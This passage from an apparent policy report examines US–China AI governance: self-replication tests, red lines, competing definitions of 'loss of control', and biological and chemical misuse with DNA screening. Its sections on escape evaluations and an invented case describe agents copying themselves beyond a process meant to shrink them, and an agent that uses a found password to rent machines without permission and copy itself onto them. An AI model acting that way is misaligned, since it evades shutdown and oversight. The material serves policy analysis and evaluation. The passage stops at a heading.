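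In February 2026 the same laboratory published a harder version. An automatic process kept shrinking the agent's service, and the agent had to keep it available. Simply adding copies to the original service didn't work for long, because the process removed them again. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate copy that the process would leave alone. Liu and colleagues tried 21 model variants:

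- 18 launched at least one new copy in some of their runs.
- Seven ever completed the escape, led by a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (70% of runs) and DeepSeek-V3 (50%).
- Several launched far more copies than they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst overall, yet escaped in only 20% of runs.

All the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests roughly ten runs per model, so small differences mean little. The models were also old by then, with none newer than mid-2025. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by METR that the length of task an AI agent can complete has doubled about every seven months. If that is roughly right, models from late 2026 would probably do much better.

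The UK's AI Security Institute has taken the component approach. Its RepliBench tests the separate skills that a self-replicating system would need, such as obtaining computing power. Component scores can overstate or understate how close a system is to replicating itself. If replication took five independent steps and a system managed each one 80% of the time, it would complete the whole chain only about a third of the time. But a system that fails one step today may need only one improvement to complete them all. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which measures autonomy more broadly, found that models had gone from completing under 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to more than 40%.

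The newest Chinese risk figures have also risen. Concordia AI reported in August 2026 that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Its earlier report, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, found that the highest loss-of-control score had risen by 50% in a year. Neither result isolates self-replication, so both are indirect evidence at best.

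### Did the Fudan systems cross the line?

Whether the Fudan systems crossed the Beijing statement's red line depends partly on how one reads "approval and assistance." A researcher who tells a model to copy itself has presumably approved the copy, so the experiment is permitted under a loose reading. But the literal wording requires both approval and assistance, and the Fudan systems copied themselves without assistance, which would cross the line. The literal reading seems better because the line concerns what a system can do, and a system that can copy itself when asked could probably also do it unasked.

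It is much less clear whether the task was hard enough. Llama and Qwen are open-weight models, so anyone can download them, and copying them requires no theft. People worry about a model that gets its weights past a company's security, finds and pays for computers, and keeps running while people try to stop it. The Fudan researchers reply that their task covered the same range of capabilities as other evaluators' replication tests. That answers the complaint that they tested less than others did, but not the complaint that all of these tests are easier than real-world self-replication.

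Results for the same two models depend heavily on the set-up. In Liu and colleagues' harder test, Llama-3.1-70B never launched a copy, while Qwen2.5-72B launched copies in 80% of runs but never escaped. On this evidence, the Fudan team probably demonstrated an important precursor and overstated it by announcing that systems had crossed the red line.

The Shanghai tests also have a gap. Liu and colleagues define self-replication as copying onto other machines or clusters, but in their 2026 test an agent could succeed by creating a new copy within the cluster it already ran on. They also told the agent that its primary mission was to keep the service available. System administrators routinely add copies of a busy service, so it's hard to tell whether an agent that does this is trying to survive or just doing its job.

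### What governments have adopted

No government appears to have written any of the five Beijing lines into law as a limit on AI systems. The weapons line comes closest to existing law, because China, the US, the UK and the EU's member states have all joined the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Those treaties bind states, though, and don't limit what a model may be able to explain.

Western lawmakers have mostly told companies to set their own red lines. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and explain how these guide their decisions. They must also define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached, so that authorities can prepare. The code covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. California's law and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish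 how they will handle catastrophic risks. None of these rules sets a common threshold for self-replication or deception. The EU's AI Act does ban some things outright, but the bans cover uses such as social scoring.

China's official safety framework lists preventing loss of control as one of its principles, but the framework is voluntary. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication without publishing the results, so outsiders can't tell what red line the company used, if any.

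### The case for and against fixed lines

The main argument for shared red lines is that a company or country that stops alone may fall behind its competitors, but has less to lose if they must stop at the same point. The Beijing signatories had this in mind when they called red lines a coordination mechanism and compared them with the Cold War efforts to avoid nuclear catastrophe. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, who work in Beijing, add that red lines should be in place before an existential threat appears, and should bind the people behind AI systems as well as the systems themselves. According to Tse and colleagues, a UN scientific panel also called for shared, standardised thresholds in July 2026.

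Critics doubt that anyone can draw the red lines in the right place. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that lists of forbidden outputs can never be complete, because developers add each entry only after something has gone wrong. It proposes looking for dangerous patterns of reasoning instead. The objection is good against such lists but weaker against the Beijing lines, which already describe broad capabilities.

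Tse and colleagues support red lines but raise a more serious difficulty. They argue that whether a capability is acceptable depends on who can get the model, whether its safeguards can be removed and how well society can defend itself. They would therefore set lower thresholds for open-weight models, and would use overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each one looks acceptable. They may well be right, but two rival governments would find it much harder to check each other's overall judgement than a test score.

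Sheehan thinks that, at this stage, it matters far more that the US and China both get better at building AI safely than that they agree to do the same things. On that view, officials would do more good by comparing tests than by negotiating the wording of agreements, though the Beijing statement called for both.

The Fudan episode supports Sheehan's priorities to some extent, but it also shows that no one has to act on the results of voluntary tests. Researchers announced in December 2024 that two widely available models had crossed a red line. Alibaba released its next generation of models within months, and Shanghai AI Laboratory was still testing the two original models more than a year later. The Beijing statement did not require Meta or Alibaba to stop, and no regulator was responsible for deciding whether the researchers were right.

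## Whether "loss of control" means the same thing on both sides

Researchers test models for self-replication mainly because a model that can copy itself would be hard to shut down. They usually call this worry "loss of control", but politicians and regulators also use the phrase for several other worries. When Xi and an American official both call for people to stay in control of AI, they may mean different things.

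### Three senses and two Chinese words

"Loss of control" has at least three senses in this debate:

- Escape: an AI system acts outside human direction, and people can't correct or stop it.
- Weapons decisions: a machine attacks a target without a person having made an informed choice.
- Spread and effects: a state or company loses its hold on the technology, including who can use it, what they learn from it and what it does to society.

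One kind of loss of control can happen without the others. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines "meaningful human control" of a weapon as requiring that operators make conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have a well-tested weapon and proper training. A drone could work as designed and still fail this test because its operator knew too little about the target. Similarly, a terrorist who gets weapons advice from an obedient model has gained information his government wanted to keep from him, but the model has not escaped human control.

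The usual Chinese term for "loss of control" is *shikong*, literally "lose control", an everyday word for a skidding car or a crowd that has turned violent. Its counterpart is *kekong*, "controllable". Chinese legislators used the phrase *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable", in the 2015 National Security Law for core network technology, where a major worry was dependence on foreign suppliers. So *kekong* can also mean that China, rather than foreigners, controls a technology.

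Li Qiang, a professor of military law (not China's premier), looked for a definition of *shikong* ("loss of control") in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that holds the Track II talks with Brookings. He found no established definition for AI in Chinese writing, where authors generally define control and treat anything short of it as *shikong*. Li separates two dimensions. In the first, a machine doesn't follow its rules or people's wishes, which includes ordinary malfunctions. In the second, people have lost the ability to manage the machine.

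Chinese experts also use "loss of control" to describe military crises. Two contributors to the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues use the phrase differently. Sun Chenghao lists loss of control over advanced AI, alongside hallucinations, as a technical risk, while Qi Haotian applies the phrase to fighting that moves too fast for commanders and escalates. The American experts list that danger separately, as an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". Their entry includes even the deliberate use of a weapon, if governments can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate the conflict.

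### How the main texts define it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses a strict version of the escape sense. Loss of control requires that AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report classes everyday misbehaviour as a reliability problem. An AI that someone deliberately told to undermine human control would still count. The definition excludes what the report calls *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they depend on AI. The report mostly discusses this in a separate section on human autonomy.

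The EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Because of the word "reliably", a model that ignored one shutdown command in ten might meet this definition long before control became impossible to regain. The wording has practical consequences because loss of control is one of four risks that providers must always assess, according to CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the AGORA archive.

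In a passage Li quotes, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 describes a more dramatic scenario, in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, which could lead it to compete with people for control. The English version calls this "loss of human control". It also uses "loss of control" for the danger that extremists might learn from AI how to make missiles or weapons of mass destruction, so an English reader could easily take the two for one risk. The Chinese version uses *tuoli renlei kongzhi*, "break away from human control", for the escape scenario and *shikong* for the weapons danger. But the Chinese version isn't consistent, because elsewhere it uses *shikong* for dangers to human survival.

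Self-awareness is the oddest part of TC260's scenario. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities by a system's observable behaviour and make no assumption about whether it is conscious. There is no accepted test for self-awareness, so a Chinese laboratory couldn't check for it. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI avoided this problem by looking at behaviour such as self-replication, and their framework is therefore closer to Bengio's report than to TC260's text.

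American definitions vary widely. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, requires that an operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcome. It also describes a much wider definition in a bipartisan Senate bill of September 2025, covering an AI system that disobeys instructions, exceeds its intended scope, resists shutdown or behaves unpredictably in ways harmful to humanity. If that definition is read literally, a chatbot that answers in English when asked for French would meet the first condition. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reviewed definitions from AI and other safety-critical industries and instead proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

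### Where the leaders' phrases fit

In his July speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The English translation of TC260's Framework 2.0 used the same words in September 2025. In the framework, they follow a clause about risks to the survival of humanity, which suggests AI escaping human control. In Xi's speech, they come straight after "abuses and malicious use", which suggests AI spreading to people who would misuse it. Xi probably didn't intend to choose between the two meanings.

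Near the end of the speech Xi also asked for measures to "forestall loss of control". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, took this as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) joins parts of two sentences in its quotation and leaves out a request to make oversight and governance "precise and effective". With those words restored, the passage could equally be about governments losing control of a fast-moving technology.

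The same memo has a better example from 2023, when Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Security Council to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and ensure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". A stop button only makes sense for a system that might otherwise keep going. But Zhang also called for preventing "autonomous machine killing" in the same passage, so he had weapons in mind too.

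Xi repeated his July phrase to Trump in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), he asked the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He was speaking about AI in general, whereas the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is about human control of weapons. In Xinhua's account, Trump proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence" but said nothing about control.

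Nine days earlier, Bessent had told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to share good practice for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Pentagon uses the term "human judgment" in its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But Bessent was talking about testing advanced models before release, which has more to do with escape or misuse than with weapons. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) cites an earlier Wall Street Journal profile that described an effort within the administration to monitor risks ranging from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse. On balance, Bessent's phrase seems to mean something close to Xi's and to be about as vague.

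British officials have been more exact. The House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warning of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", which clearly refers to loss of control in the sense of escape.

### Shared authors, citations and tests

Some of the people who define loss of control in the West work with those who define it in China. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua were senior advisers on Bengio's report, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in its writing group. China also nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the report isn't presented as representing any government's view.

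A report for the World Internet Conference, co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, is stronger evidence about officials. It describes loss-of-control scenarios as AI approaches superintelligence, according to AI Safety in China. The CAC, China's main AI regulator, organises the conference and also guides TC260's framework. It was therefore at least willing to give the escape sense a prominent platform. In July 2025 Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned of losing control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*.

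The argument from shared citations is weaker. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, points out that CAICT's experts cite German research on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and an international list of ten vulnerabilities in language models. These experts clearly follow foreign research, but both citations are about security holes, and someone could cite them without having an opinion on whether AI might escape. The borrowing may also be one-sided, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues support their definition with four works, none from a Chinese institution.

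Test categories overlap more convincingly:

| Behaviour | Framework 2.0 (escape scenario) | Bengio and colleagues | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | Yes | Yes | Under self-preservation |
| Acquiring outside resources | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |
| Deceiving people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evading oversight | No | Yes | Under scheming |
| Becoming self-aware | Yes | No | No |

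The gap on deception has since narrowed, because version 3.0 of the Chinese framework covers models that deceive their testers. The remedies are similar too. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that Framework 2.0 asks that people keep final decision-making authority and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A European regulator who wanted developers to be able to shut a model down would have little reason to object to these measures.

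### Content, stability and responsibility

The opposing argument is that Chinese officials care about control because they want to control what people read and keep society stable. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the top priority in China's binding AI rules. They describe the party's fear as AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". That is their inference, not the framework's wording. But a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, says the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. A Western text on loss of control would rarely include social stability in such a list.

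The best textual evidence is in Li's glossary entry. His measures against loss of control include "safety guardrails", a passage from Framework 2.0 about filtering a model's inputs and outputs to ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content". Here *kekong* describes a text, which is controllable if it contains nothing forbidden. The American glossary defines controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decision-making and output. That definition covers output but doesn't mention compliance with content rules. It is also very demanding, since nobody fully understands how a large model reaches its answers.

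On the Western side, the argument goes, control is about holding some company or operator responsible for what a system does. The EU code fits this because its duties fall on model providers. So does IST's definition, which is based on what "the human operator" can still do. Yet Li makes the most legalistic proposal, which is to borrow two tests that international courts have used to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group. "Overall control" means organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions, as well as funding, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts. Applied to AI, these tests raise a problem that Western lawyers would readily recognise: an agent that chooses its own steps could be under its operator's overall control but not under effective control, since nobody ordered each step.

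A commentary on the Tsinghua CISS website associates US rhetoric with existential risks from frontier models, European rhetoric with "trustworthy AI", and Chinese rhetoric with AI safety as a global public good. TC260's framework doesn't fit this scheme, because its appendix on trustworthy AI starts with human control and its principles mention threats to humanity's survival. The Trump administration also doesn't fit, because it says little about existential risk.

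The texts don't fully support either argument. Chinese and Western researchers mostly mean escape when they discuss loss of control in advanced AI. Chinese regulators mean escape too, but they also use the same terms for weapons knowledge and forbidden content. The difference matters more for diplomats drafting a joint statement than for laboratories comparing replication tests, because the phrase "human control" in a statement could commit one side to much more than the other.

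### Attempts to settle the terms

Early in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, participants found that the lack of shared definitions made it hard to understand each other's views precisely (Brookings, 2025). In response, each side's experts wrote their own glossary, and the first versions came out in 2024. Both the American glossary and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) start with weapons, so the work began with military AI and reached loss of control later.

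The experts turned to AI risks at a meeting in Munich in February 2025. They proposed 20 terms, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Li's entry on loss of control is dated December 28, 2025. Brookings added one term to its own glossary on January 20, 2026, probably the American counterpart to Li's entry.

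The two definitions overlap, but Li's is broader. The Americans define loss of control as a situation in which people are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system", including because of misalignment, deception, self-improvement or self-replication. Under Li's general definition, control is lost if either the system does not operate according to the objectives people intended or people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. The second condition nearly matches the American definition, but the first is much wider and has no American equivalent.

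The participants agreed on which words needed explaining and agreed to publish their explanations, but they didn't adopt a common definition. Brookings says its definitions are neither official nor authoritative. Separate definitions may still be more useful than a compromise text, because a negotiator can see exactly where they differ.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has worked more on awareness than on wording. It ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. In one, described in *Responding to the Unknown*, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concluded from the two exercises that the consequences of loss of control were the subject of a real knowledge gap. IST's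 experts had suspected such a gap between AI researchers and policymakers, not between China and the West.

The institute's separate visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 consisted of presentations and private meetings rather than exercises. Kelly and colleagues spoke at forums in both cities about AI becoming too autonomous and capable for people to "reliably oversee and correct". They came away convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they don't report agreement on any definition or list the points on which their Chinese counterparts disagreed. Their visit is therefore evidence of little beyond a willingness to talk about loss of control in the escape sense.

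### One event, several verdicts

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its online shop running during a sale. The agent has no permission to rent computers, but it finds a stored password, rents ten machines and copies both the shop's software and itself onto them. The shop stays open. Forty minutes later an engineer notices the bill, shuts down all ten and changes the password. The damage is a few hundred dollars.

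| Definition | Loss of control? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No | The engineer regained control quickly and cheaply |
| EU code | No, but a warning sign | Shutdown worked at the first attempt |
| Framework 2.0 (escape scenario) | No | The agent took resources and copied itself, but showed no leap in intelligence and didn't compete for power |
| Shanghai framework | Probably an early warning | The agent copied itself to other machines without supervision |
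| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No, but an indicator of it | The agent acquired resources without permission; the engineer could still reverse this |
| Brookings | Arguable | Nobody was overseeing the agent for 40 minutes, though somebody could have been |
| Tsinghua CISS | Probably | The agent broke its rules, even though it served the goal it was given |
| US Senate bill | Yes | The agent exceeded its intended scope |

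Definitions of "loss of control" don't divide by country. The widest come from a Chinese law professor and two American senators, and the strictest from an international scientific report and a Chinese standards committee. Officials at either end of the incident channel could still disagree about whether a possible loss of control was worth a warning.

If the copies had kept restarting on machines the engineer couldn't reach, nearly all of these definitions would apply. The exception is the Framework 2.0 scenario, which, read literally, requires a self-aware machine. Officials deciding when to warn each other might therefore do better to ask whether a shutdown failed and whether copies remain out of reach than to ask whether anyone has lost control.

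## Preventing biological and chemical misuse

Officials can recognize the danger of a terrorist getting weapons advice from an AI model without first agreeing on what "loss of control" means, because the model is obeying its user. Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors the "clearest opportunity for early cooperation" between China and the US, and names biological misuse as one of the logical places to start. According to GCSP, almost no government disputes that AI could help these actors make biological or chemical weapons. One of the five Beijing red lines also covers AI help with these weapons.

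### Why agreement comes easily

Neither government would gain from a terrorist attack with a pathogen, and a contagious disease could reach both countries wherever it started. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Chinese essays, Tsinghua doctoral researcher Zheng Lefeng gives two more reasons to cooperate: the subject is fairly technical and not very ideological, and the aim is to limit the most dangerous uses of AI rather than to hold back the other country's development.

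The United States and China also have a practical reason to act together. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker picks whichever country's model has the weakest restrictions. Strict refusals by American models achieve much less if a comparable Chinese model will answer, and vice versa. Chan therefore proposes common guidelines on what models should refuse, and wants the two governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse models.

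Sharing information about suspects could be difficult. In the Tsinghua collection, the law professor Li Qiang lists both terrorist attacks and attempts to split the state as threats from non-state actors, among which he includes companies, universities and NGOs. American officials would hesitate to pass on names if Beijing might treat a peaceful separatist as a terrorist. The two governments disagreed about this in 2020, when the US removed a Uyghur group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, from one of its terrorist lists over China's objections.

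### Which rules bind AI developers

According to China Daily, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warns that extremists could use AI to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It says that broad training data may include basic knowledge of these weapons, and that some systems can also look up further material. The framework is voluntary guidance, but the warning was a change from the year before, when TC260 dropped a reference to chemical and biological weapons from a safety standard.

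China's Biosecurity Law, binding since 2021, bans biological weapons and regulates laboratories, pathogens and biotechnology research. Li counts it among the laws China uses against AI misuse and notes that it requires a system for reporting incidents. But the law predates the current generation of chatbots and does not require AI developers to test models for weapons knowledge.

US federal rules on AI models don't fill this gap either. The benchmark in President Trump's June 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify for testing just because it was unusually good at helping with pathogens. CAISI can test for biological risks, but only if developers agree. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to have plans that cover expert-level help with weapons.

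The EU's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty, since chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the code of practice. METR's (2025) template for company policies defines this risk to include accidents as well as attacks, which is broader than the terrorist scenario on which Beijing and Washington agree most readily.

| | AI models | Synthetic DNA |
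|---|---|---|
| China | Framework voluntary; no specific duty to test for weapons help | Biosecurity Law binding, but no apparent general duty to screen orders |
| US | Federal testing voluntary; California law binding | Binding on recipients of federal life-science funding |
| EU | Binding duty to assess and reduce the risk | Screening in a proposed law |
| UK | Voluntary testing with the AI Security Institute | Voluntary guidance; ministers considering legislation |

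### Gene-synthesis screening

Qi Haotian of Peking University argues in the Brookings collection that AI design tools become most dangerous when laboratory oversight is weak and people can obtain materials across borders. If so, controls on materials could still stop an attack after a model's safeguards have failed, because producing a weapon takes more than advice.

In gene-synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies had an obvious interest in a safeguard that other firms would operate,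 but the manufacturers were asking to be regulated themselves.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the screening policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the standards institute NIST has checked, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

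A Chinese newspaper report, Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, presents the new US rules on synthetic DNA as a move from voluntary to mandatory screening. This slightly overstates the change. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* shows that the Biden administration had already made screened purchases a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework. The new rules mainly add checks and penalties.

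The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. According to Wang's summary of reporting in Science, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said it also leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford questioned whether NIST would get enough money for the work. Congress could close the gap for privately funded laboratories. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes a bill that would make the Commerce Department require screening by gene-synthesis providers. NTI wants lawmakers to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress.

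British and European rules are less advanced. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets expectations but imposes no legal duties. By August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 includes screening.

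China controls some of the same risks through its Biosecurity Law, which requires buyers to register equipment and biological agents that are on an official control list, and bars individuals from buying or owning them. China does not seem to have a general rule requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) lists the US, EU, UK and New Zealand as examples of places where screening has become central to biosecurity policy, but not China. However, GenScript, a supplier with large operations in China, helped found an industry group whose members screen orders voluntarily.

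Chinese suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids may end up following American screening standards without an agreement between the governments. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US market-access requirements could spread screening worldwide through commercial pressure. But a company that sells only within China would have little reason to change.

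Even universal screening would have limits. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. But its staff concede in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) that AI agents may make many current methods inadequate unless suppliers update them. They also want policies that keep would-be attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That makes sense, but it would complicate cooperation with Beijing, because if either government told the other exactly where its screening fails, that information might leak.

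### How Chinese and Western models perform

Researchers separately measure a model's knowledge and whether it refuses to share that knowledge. Results on knowledge have been worrying since at least 2025. The Virology Capabilities Test, published that April, contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities.

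The Tsinghua collection discusses a RAND study from December 2025 that used conversations instead of an exam. The researchers questioned three American models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about producing a live virus, and found their guidance relatively accurate. Neither study shows that a novice could carry out the work, and all of these models are now old. Still, Lu and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models could substantially help novices.

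In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory raised much the same concern as American companies did at about that time. No model it tested reached the red zone, but it could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

Chinese and American models have differed more in how often they refuse harmful requests. In September 2025, CAISI sent models openly malicious requests together with a common technique for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The requests were not specifically about biology, and CAISI is a US government body assessing a foreign competitor, but a gap that size is hard to explain by bias alone. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites, without giving figures, an evaluation in which a newer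 model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, refused requests for biological weapons less reliably than American models. Refusals matter less for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

Neither kind of test covers specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found potential for misuse in 23% of the high-performing tools. Many of these aren't chatbots, so a shared list of questions to refuse would do little to prevent their misuse.

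### The dispute over verifying the Biological Weapons Convention

Agreement becomes much harder when the suspected weapon-maker is a government. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Diplomats spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and laboratory visits. In July 2001 the US rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch a determined cheat and could expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. China supports a legally binding protocol and blames the US for the deadlock.

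The American objection has some merit. Michael O'Hanlon points out in the Brookings collection that biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that make other kinds of arms control easier to verify. The same equipment can serve either a vaccine project or a weapons programme. But rejecting the protocol left member states with no routine way to settle their suspicions.

In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". An AI system could perhaps search research papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. But it would need data that governments now keep to themselves, and someone would have to decide who ran it and what happened after an alarm. It also would not meet China's long-standing demand for a negotiated,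 legally binding protocol. Beijing could support giving inspectors AI tools but reject an American system that replaced inspectors.

Accusations from both sides make it harder to share the data. The US State Department has long assessed that China once had an offensive biological weapons programme and has questioned whether China fully eliminated it. Chinese officials deny this and have demanded explanations of American work at Fort Detrick, an army research site in Maryland, and at US-supported laboratories in Ukraine.

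Disputes over the origin of Covid-19 have deepened the distrust. In April 2025 the White House published a web page blaming a laboratory leak in Wuhan. That month the Chinese government released a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared in the US first. In June, a World Health Organization expert group said that China had not provided early genetic sequences and laboratory information that the group needed to assess the virus's origin. In his UN speech, Trump linked the pandemic to his proposal for AI verification, which he made shortly after blaming Covid-19 on reckless experiments abroad.

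This history affects even the policies on which the two sides might cooperate. The May 2025 order that led to the new screening policy also ended federal funding for dangerous pathogen research in "countries of concern" such as China. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration listed international research without proper oversight among the work it considers too risky to pursue. Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) identifies "safeguarding biological data" as an area for further work in China. Both governments are therefore tightening control over information and research that scientists would need to share.

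Screening DNA orders may be easier to agree on than inspections. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that screening fits the convention because it controls access to prohibited material without hampering peaceful uses. It proposes that member states recognise this explicitly and develop best practices together. The argument could appeal to Beijing, which has often objected to Western controls on technology for peaceful purposes. Screening wouldn't reveal a secret state programme, however, since a government can make its own DNA.

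### Where chemical weapons differ

Unlike biological weapons, chemical weapons are subject to international inspections. China and the US both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors visit declared industrial plants and monitor the destruction of old weapons, including those that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. Members can also request a short-notice inspection of a site they suspect, but none ever has.

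A toxic chemical doesn't spread from person to person as an infection can, so a chemical attack is less likely than a biological one to grow into a global catastrophe. But chemical orders are harder to screen, because industry uses many of the relevant chemicals in large quantities and there is no step like DNA synthesis at which suppliers could check most orders.

The evidence on AI help with chemistry is also older and more limited. Lu and colleagues describe 2023 tests with OpenAI in which a model without safeguards helped non-experts understand complex chemical processes faster than ordinary searching did. The model could help with planning but could not carry out or check a real synthesis. According to the RAND study, a Norwegian extremist managed complex chemistry for explosives without any such model, which suggests that determination sometimes matters more than expert advice.

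OPCW inspectors can do little to stop an individual terrorist. They visit sites that governments declare, not improvised laboratories, and have no mandate to test AI models. To stop individuals, the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on each member state to pass and enforce criminal laws against the activities it prohibits.

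## AI-enabled cyber attack as shared danger and mutual accusation

Neither China nor the US admits to having biological weapons, but both openly maintain military cyber forces, and their intelligence services break into foreign networks. This makes cyber attack a harder subject for talks than biological misuse, though Xiao names both as logical places to start. Officials from the two countries can discuss a terrorist seeking help with a pathogen as an outside threat, but the suspect in an attack on a power grid may be the other government.

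Testing is also more awkward, because a test of whether a model can break into a water company's computers shows how useful the model would be to an attacker, and perhaps where those computers are weak. The NSA, which protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, could hardly share its classified cyber benchmark with China. Chinese officials have probably also noticed former US officials' argument in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into China's vulnerabilities.

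### Mythos, Glasswing and the June restrictions

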